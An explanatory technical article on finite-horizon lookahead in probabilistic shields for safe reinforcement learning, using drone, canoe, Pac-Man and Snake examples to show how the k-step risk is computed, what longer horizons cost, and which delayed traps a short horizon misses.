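# Finite-horizon lookahead in probabilistic shields, and what cutting the horizon costs

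## What is a probabilistic shield, and what is its horizon?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Over many attempts the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as it can find. Some errors during training may be crashes. Penalizing crashes makes them rarer, but even a fully trained agent is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A shield is a separate component that uses a model of the surroundings to compute how risky each action is, and blocks or replaces the risky ones before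 they take effect. A probabilistic shield allows a small chance of harm instead of requiring none.

Könighofer and colleagues explain the idea with a drone that has to deliver a package between buildings in wind. Each cell of the map is a state, and the drone's actions are to fly north, east, south or west. The wind blows from the southwest, so no action has a certain result. In cell 4A, for instance, the drone has a building directly to its east. If it flies north, it reaches 4B with probability p, and the wind pushes it into the building at 5B with probability 1 − p.

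A description like this, with states, actions and a probability for every possible move, is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the drone got there. The cells that contain a building are the unsafe states, and entering one counts as a safety violation. Requirements that involve time or order, such as a delivery deadline, can be handled the same way by adding information to the states, so that breaching the requirement also means reaching an unsafe state. Software can then use the model to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state, with no need to fly the drone. This is called probabilistic model checking. Its results are only as accurate as the model, and they don't account for any building that the map omits.

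### Offering a list or overriding a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the choice if it is too risky. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) described both in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, calling them "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) instead uses "pre-shield" for a shield that operates during training and "post-shield" for one added afterwards.

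Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as an input. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, but the agent may credit the reward to the action it chose when the shield had replaced that action with another. The difference hardly matters for calculating risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert either kind into the other. A pre-shield made from a post-shield allows the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged, and a post-shield made from a pre-shield needs only a rule for replacing the actions that the pre-shield forbids.

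### Why a shield allows any risk at all

Alshiekh and colleagues built absolute shields, which treat the environment as an opponent in a game and allow an action only if the agent can then avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the opponent does. Such a shield has to intervene early. In one of their examples, a car is heading for a cliff, and the shield must keep it out of every state from which it can no longer brake in time. In another, a water tank holds 100 litres, and its inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even though that level is still safe.

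Randomness makes this standard hard to meet. The drone in cell 4A can fly north and risk a gust, or fly east into the wall. If the shield treats the wind as an opponent, neither action is safe. By the same reasoning, the shield in the example of Könighofer and colleagues also rules out cells from which the wind could force a crash two or three steps later. Sensors and motors occasionally fail, and other aircraft may behave oddly. A shield that assumes the worst about all of them may leave the agent with almost no allowed actions, or no policy may satisfy it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed comparing probabilities, so that the shield can treat an action that leads to a violation once in ten thousand flights differently from one that does so every other flight.

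### Risk within k steps

To compare actions, the shield assigns each one a number, based in part on the k-step risk of a state. For a state s, this risk is written v_k(s) and is the smallest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s within k steps. The number k is the horizon, which papers also write as h, H or n. The eventual risk, v_∞(s), is the same probability with no limit on the number of steps. Any path that reaches an unsafe state within k steps also does so within any longer horizon, so v_k(s) never falls as k grows, and it never exceeds v_∞(s).

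The value of an action follows from the value of the states to which it may lead. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Then

v_k(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The action itself uses up one of the k steps, which is why the right-hand side has k − 1. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use this definition in a software library that computes shields, and it covers the eventual risk as well if one sets k to infinity.

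An example with illustrative figures shows how the horizon k affects the risks calculated on the drone's map. Suppose the wind diverts the drone 5% of the time, the drone may fly only north or east, and the air north of the building is clear. In cell 4A, next to the building, flying north has a one-step risk of 0.05 and flying east has a risk of 1, so the lowest risk is 0.05. In 3A, one cell further west, neither action can cause a crash in a single step, so both have a risk of zero with k = 1. With k = 2, flying north still has a risk of zero, but flying east has a risk of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, because it leads to 4A with probability 0.95 and otherwise to the harmless cell 4B. Longer horizons give the same values, so 0.0475 is also the eventual risk of flying east.

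The calculation assumes that an agent in cell 4A will fly north, with a risk of 0.05, even though it could fly straight into the wall. In general, v_k(s, a) is the risk of taking action a in state s and then behaving as safely as possible. The real risk within those k steps is at least this high, and it may be much higher for an agent pursuing reward. Jansen and colleagues considered having the shield assume the worst possible behaviour after the action instead. That would give a real guarantee, but it could leave the agent with no permitted action in some states, and they judged that it might restrict learning too much. The rationale for assuming the safest behaviour is that the shield will still be there at the next step, so for now it only has to ensure that a sufficiently safe continuation exists. This may not be enough over a long run, since each step may add a little more risk.

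### Three rules for blocking

Under the simplest rule, the shield allows action a in state s if v_k(s, a) ≤ ε, where ε is an absolute threshold. Könighofer and colleagues tested this rule on their drone with a horizon of 20 steps, a 5% chance of the wind displacing the drone, and ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. With ε at 0, it flew all the way round the buildings and earned less reward. Violations during training fell as ε fell.

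Jansen and colleagues preferred a relative rule, on the ground that in some states every action is dangerous and an absolute threshold then gives no guidance. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available. It allows action a if

δ · v_k(s, a) ≤ the lowest k-step risk of any action in s,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions survive, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, so a larger δ means a stricter shield, whereas a larger ε means a laxer one. At δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. That is generous where the lowest risk is 0.4 and severe where it is 0.001. It is severest where the safest action has a risk of exactly zero, because then any positive δ blocks every action whose risk is not also zero. In cell 3A, for example, the relative rule forbids flying east as soon as k is 2, and permits it when k is 1. The rule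 does have the convenience that at least one action always passes, a property that *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also relies on.

An absolute threshold, by contrast, can rule out every action. If ε is 0.03, no action in cell 4A qualifies, since even flying north has a risk of 0.05. The shield then needs a fallback rule. The usual one, which Pranger and Könighofer adopt for pre-shielding, permits only the action or actions with the lowest computed risk. A designer can instead fix an emergency action in advance, such as braking or landing. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) permits every action whose risk is within a small margin κ of the safest action's risk. The rule comes from *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the 2026 experiments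 with adaptive shielding, κ is 0.01 by default and the threshold is 0.05.

A shield may need its fallback often. In one of the five test problems of Brorholt and colleagues, where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, their shield was in fallback most of the time. In such states the threshold has no effect, and the agent's safety depends on whether the actions are ranked correctly. Even when the fallback is never needed, ε applies to one decision at a time and does not cap the risk of the whole flight. Heck and colleagues stress that standard probabilistic shields do not keep the overall probability of a violation below a stated limit.

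### A window that moves with the agent

Most of these shields use a moving window, which means they apply their rule afresh in every state with the same k. If k is 10, the first decision covers steps 1 to 10, the second covers steps 2 to 11, and so on. The shield therefore doesn't account for a danger at step 11 until the agent has taken its first step, and by then it may be too late to avoid it.

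Some designers compute the risks in advance and store them in a table, as Jansen and colleagues did. Others compute them while the agent is operating. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), the shield analyses the options for the next decision while the agent is busy with one task. Both approaches use the same window, which starts from the current state, and neither accounts for risks that the agent has already run.

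The horizon is easy to confuse with two other numbers in the same experiments. One is the length of an episode, a single attempt at the task from start to finish. An episode may last hundreds of steps while the shield looks only ten steps ahead. It may also be shorter than the horizon, in which case the extra lookahead has no effect. The aircraft episodes of Brorholt and colleagues end after 20 steps, so a horizon of 100 adds nothing over a horizon of 20.

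The other number is the discount factor, γ, which applies to the agent's reward and not to the shield. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, so distant rewards count for less. Jansen and colleagues trained an agent to play the arcade game Pac-Man with γ = 0.8 and a shield whose horizon was 10 steps. Being caught by a ghost carried a 500-point penalty. In the agent's estimate, that penalty weighs about 54 points from ten steps away (500 × 0.8¹⁰) and about 43 from eleven. The shield's risk instead includes any capture within ten steps at full weight and leaves out later ones.

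The edge is sharp because, when no steps remain, the calculation assigns zero risk to every state that is not already unsafe, even one from which no escape is possible. Some shields look only a short way ahead. Probabilistic logic shielding, which does not need a complete model of the environment, typically considers only one or a few steps, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026). The drone is a mild example of the consequences. With ε = 0.03 and k = 1, the shield lets it fly east from 3A at a computed risk of zero, but if it arrives in 4A, even the best action has a 5% chance of ending in the wall. With k = 2, the shield would have blocked the move. One more step was enough there, but a designer seldom knows beforehand how many steps a danger will take to unfold.

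## How is the k-step risk computed, and why stop at k?

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the horizon. When no steps remain, nothing more can happen, so the risk of a state depends only on whether it is already unsafe:

v_0(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

With k steps to go, an unsafe state keeps the value 1, because the violation has already happened. Every other state takes the value of its safest action:

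v_k(s) = min_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v_{k−1}(s′).

The sum is the action's risk v_k(s, a) from the previous section, and the minimum is the lowest such risk among the actions. The software computes v_1 for every state from v_0, then v_2 from v_1, and so on up to v_k. It doesn't need to list the possible paths, whose number can double or triple with each step, because v_{k−1} already gives the risk over the remaining steps.

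The truncation error comes entirely from the 0 in the first formula, which is assigned even to states where a crash is already unavoidable. The rest of the recursion is exact, given the model.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented almost the same recursion for a trained controller. Theirs has no minimum over actions because the controller's action in each state is already fixed. It therefore gives that controller's risk within k steps rather than the lowest achievable risk.

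### A canoe above a waterfall

This and later sections use an example with illustrative figures, in which a canoe is on a river above a waterfall. The state is the canoe's distance from the edge, from 0 to 20. Distance 0 is the waterfall, the only unsafe state, and distance 20 is the bank, where the canoe is safe for good. At every distance in between, the agent can choose "Drift" or "Paddle". "Drift" earns reward and moves the canoe one unit closer to the waterfall. "Paddle" earns nothing and moves it one unit closer or one unit further away, each with probability ½.

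When k = 1, only distance 1 carries any risk, because no other position is within one step of the edge. Drifting from there goes over the edge for certain and paddling goes over half the time, so v_1(1) = ½. When k = 2, distance 2 also carries risk. Paddling from there leads to distance 1 with probability ½, where the one-step risk is ½, and otherwise to distance 3, where it is zero, so v_2(2) = ¼. Each increase of 1 in k extends the risk one unit further from the edge, so it reaches distance 5 when k = 5. The value there is (½)⁵, or 3.1%, the probability that five strokes in a row go the wrong way. When k is 4 or less, both actions at distance 5 have a computed risk of zero, which gives no reason to prefer paddling.

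Being closer to the edge is never safer, so paddling is always the safest action in this river. The k-step risk is then the probability that a canoeist who does nothing but paddle goes over within k steps. From distance 5 it grows like this:

| Horizon k | Risk from distance 5 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 10.9% |
| 20 | 26.3% |
| 50 | 48.0% |
| 100 | 61.7% |
| 200 | 71.2% |
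| no limit | 75% |

The last row takes only a short calculation. When a paddling canoeist has unlimited time, the risk at each distance is the average of the risks at the two neighbouring distances. The values therefore lie on a straight line from 1 at the waterfall to 0 at the bank, which gives v_∞ = 1 − d/20 at distance d, or 75% at distance 5. The step-by-step recursion approaches 75% slowly. It needs a horizon of just over 300 steps to come within one percentage point, because a canoeist who keeps paddling from distance 5 takes 75 steps on average to reach the waterfall or the bank, and some trips last far longer.

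A shield that looks 10 steps ahead therefore computes a risk of about 11%, when the true risk for the safest possible canoeist is 75%. Designers of shields know that a finite horizon leaves out later risk, and they give three reasons for accepting this: the computation a longer horizon requires, the behaviour of long-run risk, and errors in the model.

### What a longer horizon costs

The k-step risk is quick to compute for a model that fits in a computer's memory. Könighofer and colleagues note that the time needed is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The canoe has 19 positions where the agent must choose between two actions, so each additional step means evaluating 38 more actions. A horizon of 200 takes ten times as long as a horizon of 20, but both computations finish almost instantly.

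Software can also compute the eventual risk for such models, either by solving a set of equations, as with the straight line above, or by repeating the recursion until the values settle. Heck and colleagues computed eventual risks for four test problems, the largest with 87,000 states, and each took less than a second, so computing time is no reason to stop at k for a known model of that size.

A model can be too large to write down, usually because each state has to record the position of every moving object. Five figures in a maze with 250 open squares can be arranged in 250⁵ ways, or about 10¹². Sweeping over all these states is infeasible, but a shield checking one decision needs only the states that the agent and its surroundings can reach from the current state within k steps. From distance 5, for example, a canoe with k = 5 can reach only distances 0 to 10. A short horizon therefore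 reduces the number of states as well as the number of sweeps, and having fewer states saves far more computation.

Lengthening the horizon adds much more computing time to a local calculation than to a full sweep. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* measured this in a two-player version of the video game Snake, where a shield kept the learning agent's snake from colliding with its opponent. Before each decision, the software built a small model of everything that could happen until the agent reached its next junction and for h turns after that, where h is the horizon. It then computed the risk of each corridor. The experimenters timed 200 calculations for every horizon from 10 to 29. Up to a horizon of 17, every calculation took less than a second. At 20, the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three. Near 30, the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest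 calculations took minutes.

Computing time grew exponentially with the horizon in those tests because each extra turn added new states. In a full sweep the number of states is fixed, so the time grows only linearly with the horizon. The time in the tests depended on the horizon rather than the size of the full game, since making the snakes longer hardly changed it, although the number of possible positions on the whole board grows exponentially with their length.

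The software also saved time by reusing earlier calculations. Once the opponent had chosen a corridor, the shield could discard the futures in which the opponent chose differently, keep most of the values it had already computed, and recalculate from the new starting point. A corridor with a computed risk of zero needed no recalculation, since it was safe whatever the opponent did.

Similar growth occurs in shields that use other methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that applies logical rules to noisy sensor readings and compiles the rules into a circuit that computes the probability of a violation. To look further ahead in Pac-Man, the shield needs additional sensors for more distant ghosts. The paper reports that the circuit's size and evaluation time both grow exponentially with the horizon.

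A finite horizon can make an infinite model manageable. Bacci and Parker studied controllers that had to balance a pole on a cart or control a pendulum, where position and speed vary continuously. In their model, each step has only finitely many possible outcomes, so a single starting state leads to finitely many states within k steps. To cover a whole range of starting states at once, they grouped nearby states into blocks and needed to build the resulting model only to depth k.

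### Building the Pac-Man shield

Jansen and colleagues combined these savings in their shield for Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Their shield looks 10 steps ahead.

The largest saving came from leaving the dots out of the model, not from limiting the horizon. A complete model has to record which dots the player has eaten, and each dot doubles the number of states. Dots affect the score but not the danger, so Jansen and colleagues could omit them, which reduced the model for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

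That was still far too many to analyse the whole maze at once, so they built a separate model of the next ten steps from each state in which the player had to make a decision. Many of these models had roughly a million states, but the program could discard each one when it had finished, which kept memory use low. Several processor cores could also work on different states at the same time. The calculation left out ghosts too far away to reach the player within the ten-step horizon.

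They also analysed the ghosts one at a time and then combined the results. If one ghost catches the player with probability p and another, independently, with probability q, the probability that at least one catches the player is p + q − pq. Risks of 10% and 20% give 28%. This avoids modelling all the ghosts moving at once, but it can make the combined risk too low, because each separate calculation assumes the best escape from its own ghost. Suppose the player is in a long corridor and ghosts are approaching from both ends. The player could escape either ghost alone by moving away from it, so both separate risks may be zero. The combined risk is then also zero, although the player is trapped. Jansen and colleagues report that with three or four ghosts their shield couldn't keep the player from being surrounded before finishing the game. They attribute this to the ten-step horizon, but treating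 the ghosts separately could have contributed.

Even with all these savings, the construction took a good deal of work:

| Maze size | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 |

The largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core, which Jansen and colleagues round to six. Four cores in parallel could in principle have finished in under an hour and a half. An average call took 0.07 seconds, so most of the small models probably had well under a million states.

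In their second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, they saved work by shielding only between two and eight of the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic was heaviest. An online shield takes this further by analysing only the decisions that come up. Six hours of computation may be acceptable when it is done in advance, but a shield that runs during a game of Snake has to finish its analysis before the snake reaches the next corner.

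### Setting the horizon in software, or sampling it

In current tools the horizon is a number in a query. TempestPy, the library that Pranger and Könighofer describe, accepts a model and a line such as

Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]

which asks for the smallest probability of reaching a state labelled "unsafe" within 15 steps. Without the "<=15", the same line asks for the eventual risk. A designer can try a different threshold on the stored risks, whereas a different horizon calls for a new computation. In the software of Brorholt and colleagues, the horizon is likewise an ordinary setting, with a default of 100 steps. Both tools make it easy to change k, provided that the model is small enough for the calculation. TempestPy still has to list the model's states individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

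When no such model exists, or it is too big even for ten steps, a shield can estimate the risk by simulation. It starts from the current state, plays out many possible futures of k steps each, called rollouts, and counts how many reach an unsafe state. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two methods of this kind. Bounded prescience shielding, developed for Atari video games, runs the rollouts in a simulator of the game. Latent shielding replaces the simulator with a world model, a learned approximation of how the environment behaves, which works with a compressed description of each state. This reduces computation enough for the shield to look 15 steps ahead during training.

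The computation needed for a rollout grows in proportion to its length, however many states the environment has, but the resulting risk estimate is approximate. A thousand five-step rollouts of a paddling canoe would put the risk from distance 5 at 3.1%, give or take about half a percentage point. Rare dangers are harder to estimate. If the risk is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the thousand rollouts contains a violation, in which case the estimate will be zero.

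Rollouts also need a policy to choose the actions, and they measure the risk of that policy. Latent shielding uses the agent's learned policies. If the simulated canoeist tends to drift, all the rollouts may end in the waterfall within five steps, although v_5 is only 3.1%. This estimate may better reflect what the agent will actually do, but it is not an estimate of v_k, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other.

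### Does the risk always tend to one in the long run?

The second reason for a finite horizon would apply even with unlimited computing speed. Könighofer and colleagues argue that an event with a very small probability at every moment will eventually happen with probability one, so a shield with an unlimited horizon would be almost as conservative as an absolute shield. Jansen and colleagues likewise observe that the long-run probability of a violation is often one.

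If the probability of a violation is p at every step, whatever the agent does, then the probability of at least one violation in k steps is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.1%, this probability is 1% over 10 steps, 9.5% over 100, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 5,000.

If every action has an eventual risk of one, the risk can't distinguish between them, and the shield blocks nothing under either an absolute threshold or the relative rule. No action meets the absolute threshold, so the usual fallback permits the actions with the lowest risk, which is all of them. The relative rule also permits every action, because δ times 1 is never more than 1.

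Risks that are equal in the long run can differ over a finite horizon. If an aircraft can stay in either of two regions, one with a hazard of 0.1% per step and the other with a hazard of 1%, the eventual risk is one in both. Over 100 steps, the risks are 9.5% and 63%, so a shield can tell which region is safer.

Something similar can happen when the eventual risk is merely high. At distance 5, drifting has a ten-step risk of 18.0%, against 10.9% for paddling. The eventual risks are 80% and 75%, which are much closer in proportion. Under the relative rule with δ = 0.8, a shield with a horizon of 10 blocks drifting, since 0.8 × 18.0% is more than 10.9%. With no limit on the horizon, it allows drifting, since 0.8 × 80% is less than 75%. So a longer horizon doesn't always make a shield with a relative rule stricter.

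However, the argument requires a hazard that the agent can never escape. In a model with finitely many states, the eventual risk is below one exactly when the agent has some chance of reaching a place where it can stay safe forever. For the canoe, that place is the bank, so its eventual risk from distance 5 is 75% rather than 100%. If the bank were at distance 100, the eventual risk would be 95%, and on a river with no bank it would be 100%. The 20-step risk is 26.3% in all three cases, because a canoe that starts at distance 5 can't reach even the nearest bank and then the waterfall within 20 steps. A shield with that horizon therefore computes the same risk for a river that the canoeist might leave as for one where every trip ends in the waterfall.

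Reaching a goal can have the same effect as reaching the bank. If a delivery takes 50 steps and the hazard is 0.1% per step, the risk for the whole trip is 4.9%. Looking further ahead does not change that figure, provided that the drone lands at the end and the model treats a landed drone as safe.

An agent may also be able to avoid the danger altogether. Heck and colleagues used a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone deliveries and a device that has to manage its power supply. In all four problems, some policy had exactly zero risk of ever reaching an unsafe state from the initial state. An agent choosing at random eventually reached one with a probability of 73% in the corridor and 96% in the smaller drone problem. But the risk that matters to a shield is that of the safest policy, which did not tend to one in these problems.

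Pranger and Könighofer used a shield with an unlimited horizon for an agent that had to cross slippery ground beside a pool of lava to reach a goal. The agent had a 10% chance of slipping sideways on each slippery tile. The shield used the eventual risk, with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. With either threshold, the agent stayed out of the lava almost entirely and learned to earn a high reward early in training. Neither threshold could have had this effect if the eventual risk had been 100% everywhere.

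Whether the risk tends to one can also depend on what the designer leaves out of the model. A real game of Pac-Man ends when the player has eaten every dot. Jansen and colleagues left the dots out of their safety model, so the player cannot win and the ghosts keep chasing until they catch it. The eventual risk in that model would include captures that could only happen after a real game was over. A finite horizon is a reasonable repair, but adding some approximate way of ending the game might have been another.

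### Errors in the model

The third reason to stop at k is model error. Jansen and colleagues learned how ghosts behave by watching them in small mazes, so their probabilities were only approximations, and they warn that the resulting errors accumulate as the horizon grows. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* repeats the warning. A small error in one step puts the agent in slightly the wrong place in the calculation, and the next step starts from there and adds its own error.

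In the canoe example, suppose the designer believes a stroke goes the wrong way 50% of the time, but the true figure could be anything from 45% to 55%. The five-step risk from distance 5 then lies between 1.8% and 5.0%, the 20-step risk between 15% and 41%, and the eventual risk between 35% and 97%. The higher figure is about 2.7 times the lower one at every horizon, but the gap between them grows from about 3 percentage points to 62. That growth matters when the shield uses an absolute threshold, because the threshold is a limit in percentage points.

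Brorholt and colleagues build this kind of uncertainty into the recursion. Their software uses the agent's own experience to estimate each probability as a range instead of a single value. At every step, the "robust" version of the shield uses the least favourable probabilities in these ranges, and the "optimistic" version uses the most favourable ones. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it. For the canoe, a robust shield with an unlimited horizon would use the 97% figure.

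Wide ranges can make such a shield almost uninformative. At the start of training, when there was little data, the robust shield of Brorholt and colleagues rated nearly every action as too risky and relied on its fallback. After one or two model updates with more data, it could apply its normal threshold most of the time in four of the five test problems, using the same horizon. The exception was the aircraft problem, where the other plane's random movements took longer to learn.

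Stopping early keeps accumulated errors out of the result, but it doesn't make the result a more accurate estimate of the eventual risk. In the worst case for the canoe, strokes go the wrong way 55% of the time and the true eventual risk is 97%. The designer's mistaken model gives 75% with no limit on the horizon and 3.1% with a horizon of five. The longer calculation contains more error from the model but is much closer to the truth, because the shorter one counts no risk after the fifth step.

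## Which delayed traps does a short horizon miss?

A driver who brakes too late may have a few seconds before the collision but can no longer prevent it. The driver has passed the point of no return, the last decision that could have avoided the violation. The delay is the number of steps from that decision to the violation, including the step on which the agent acts. If the agent can postpone the violation, for instance by braking, the longest possible delay is what matters, because v_k assumes the safest policy, and over k steps, postponing the violation to step k + 1 is as safe as avoiding it.

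A delayed trap is a state from which a violation will probably occur whatever the agent does, but more than k steps later, so the k-step calculation does not include it. Whether a state is a delayed trap therefore depends on k as well as the environment.

### A risk of exactly zero

The canoe's river has no sharp point of no return, since a canoeist who keeps paddling always has some chance of reaching the bank. Suppose we add one by giving the agent a third action at distance 5, "Turn off", which takes the canoe into a winding channel with sheer sides and a current too strong to paddle against. Turning off takes one step, and the current carries the canoe over the waterfall eight steps later, for a total delay of nine steps. The computed risk of turning off is therefore 1 when k is 9 or more, but 0 when k is 8 or less, because no path through the channel reaches the waterfall in fewer than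 nine steps.

Designers can't fix this with a stricter threshold, because an action with a computed risk of zero passes an absolute threshold even when ε is zero. The relative rule also allows the action, because δ times zero is zero, which can't exceed the lowest available risk.

The moving window doesn't help either. With k = 8, the shield computes a risk of 1 as soon as the canoe enters the channel, which is one step too late. With k = 5, it does so three steps after that. By then every action has the same risk, so the fallback permits them all.

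A picture in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the same problem with a robot, two vats of acid and a conveyor belt. The robot can look two squares ahead, which is enough to avoid one of the vats. The belt leads to the other vat, which is out of range when the robot decides whether to step on. Once on the belt, the robot can't avoid falling in. If the belt moved one square per step and the vat were ten squares along, the robot would need a horizon of 11, one step for getting on and ten for the ride.

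### How a shield can push the agent into a trap

A short horizon can make the shield block the better action, as well as fail to block a bad one. Suppose the agent must choose between action A, which carries a 2% risk now and none later, and action B, which carries no risk within five steps and a 50% risk afterwards. With k = 5, the shield computes a risk of 2% for A and 0% for B, so it can block A and allow B.

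An absolute threshold of 1% blocks A and allows B. The relative rule does the same for any positive δ, since δ × 2% is more than zero. An agent that chose between A and B at random would have a 26% chance of a violation, and the shield raises it to 50%. Without the shield, the agent could learn from its accidents to prefer A, but the shield keeps it from ever trying A.

The fallback makes the same mistake when no action meets the threshold. If a nearby hazard adds three percentage points to both near-term risks, A has a five-step risk of 5% and B has one of 3%. Neither meets a threshold of 1%, so a fallback that permits only the action with the lowest computed risk permits B and blocks A. Brorholt and colleagues use a more lenient fallback that also permits actions within one percentage point of the safest, but it still blocks A, whose risk is two points higher than B's.

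How much further the shield must look depends on when B's risk arrives. If all of it falls on step 6 in the original example, a horizon of 6 is enough to rank the actions correctly. If it instead arrives at one percentage point per step from step 6 to step 55, the computed risks are equal at k = 7, and A's is lower from k = 8. Neither action then meets the 1% threshold, but the fallback correctly permits only A.

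With no limit on the horizon, the relative rule also gets this choice right. Heck and colleagues define the rule using eventual risk, which is 2% for A and 50% for B, so it allows A and blocks B whenever δ is more than 0.04. Their additive version uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. With k = 5, an additive rule with a margin of at least two percentage points would permit A, but it would still permit B.

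The side channel has the same effect on the canoe. At distance 5, with k = 8, the three actions have these risks:

| Action | Risk within 8 steps | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 10.9% | 80% |
| Paddle | 5.5% | 75% |
| Turn off | 0% | 100% |

With a threshold of 5%, the shield blocks drifting and paddling and leaves only turning into the channel, which is certain to end in the waterfall. The channel also lowers the calculated risks of the other two actions. Without it, the eight-step risks would be 12.5% for drifting and 7.0% for paddling. With it, the calculation counts a canoeist who returns to distance 5 as safe, because they can turn into the channel and not reach the waterfall before the horizon ends.

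### When a finite horizon is enough

In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, these failures can't happen if every decision that makes a violation unavoidable leads to it within a known number of steps H, and k is at least H. Any action that takes the agent into a trap then has a computed risk of 1. If the agent starts outside every trap, at least one action keeps it outside and has a computed risk of 0. Any threshold below 1 separates the two. The same holds at each later step, so an agent behind this shield never enters a trap, however long it runs.

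Such a limit always exists in a deterministic model with finitely many states. If the agent could avoid unsafe states for more steps than there are trapped states, it would visit one of the trapped states twice. It could then repeat that loop forever, so it wasn't trapped. But this argument only shows that H is at most the number of trapped states plus one, which may be far too large for a practical horizon.

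A search backwards from the unsafe states can find a smaller limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe one for absolute shields, which treat the wind as an opponent. The search starts with the buildings on the drone's map. Each round adds the cells from which the wind can force the drone into a cell already collected, whichever action the drone chooses. A cell added in round 3 is up to three steps from a crash. The search ends when a round adds nothing, and H is the number of the last round that added a cell, plus one for the step into that cell. This method treats every gust as certain to blow the wrong way, so many of the cells it finds carry only a small risk in real wind.

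For continuous states, such as the position and speed of a car, counting states gives no limit, so a designer has to assume one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some number of steps H*, whatever the agent does. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. In their example, a car is approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop, even if it brakes at once, and H* is the time it needs to stop. Because H* counts from the irrecoverable state and not from the decision before it, a shield would need k to be at least H* + 1.

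Thomas and colleagues use a penalty instead of a shield. In their calculation, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives a reward of −C at every later step. The penalty must outweigh anything the agent could earn on the way, and the discount factor γ shrinks a distant penalty. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the paper requires

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^(H*) − r_max.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C must exceed about 0.11 when H* is 10, 1.7 when H* is 100 and 151 when H* is 500. The proof omits the step that takes the agent into the irrecoverable state, so the exponent should be H* + 1. The correction is small here, raising the figure for H* = 10 to about 0.12.

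Their main theorem extends this to an agent with an imperfect model. For each action, the model predicts a set of possible next states, and the agent plans for the worst of them. The theorem requires a deterministic environment, the limit H*, a large enough C and predictions that always include the true next state. Under these conditions, the agent chooses a safe action in any state where at least one action has a worst-case value of at least r_min / (1 − γ), the total discounted reward from earning r_min forever. A safe action here leads to neither a violation nor an irrecoverable state.

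The requirement on the worst-case value may fail in unfamiliar states. A model with little data must predict many possible next states to be sure of including the true one, and the worst of them may be so bad that no action meets the requirement. Thomas and colleagues think the requirement is plausible for states the agent has already visited.

They tested a practical version on four simulated robots, predicting 10 steps ahead, and it caused far fewer violations than the model-free methods they compared it with. However, the theorem doesn't cover those tests. The software averaged over several models' predictions because they found planning for the worst one too cautious, and the true H* was unknown.

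Some hazards have short delays. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games and called a property "shallow" if a safe strategy always existed at most 10 frames before any violation. This is the bounded-delay condition, measured back from the violation. For example, a player about to step out of bounds in the basketball game Double Dunk could have avoided it by turning round a few frames earlier. A shield that looked only three steps ahead fixed all the violations that Giacobbe and colleagues considered simple.

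### When the violation is uncertain or the delay has no limit

The condition is much weaker in a random environment. Most risky states there are neither traps nor perfectly safe, and their risk may accumulate gradually. For example, a canoeist paddling from distance 5 has an eventual risk of 75%, and no finite horizon includes all of it.

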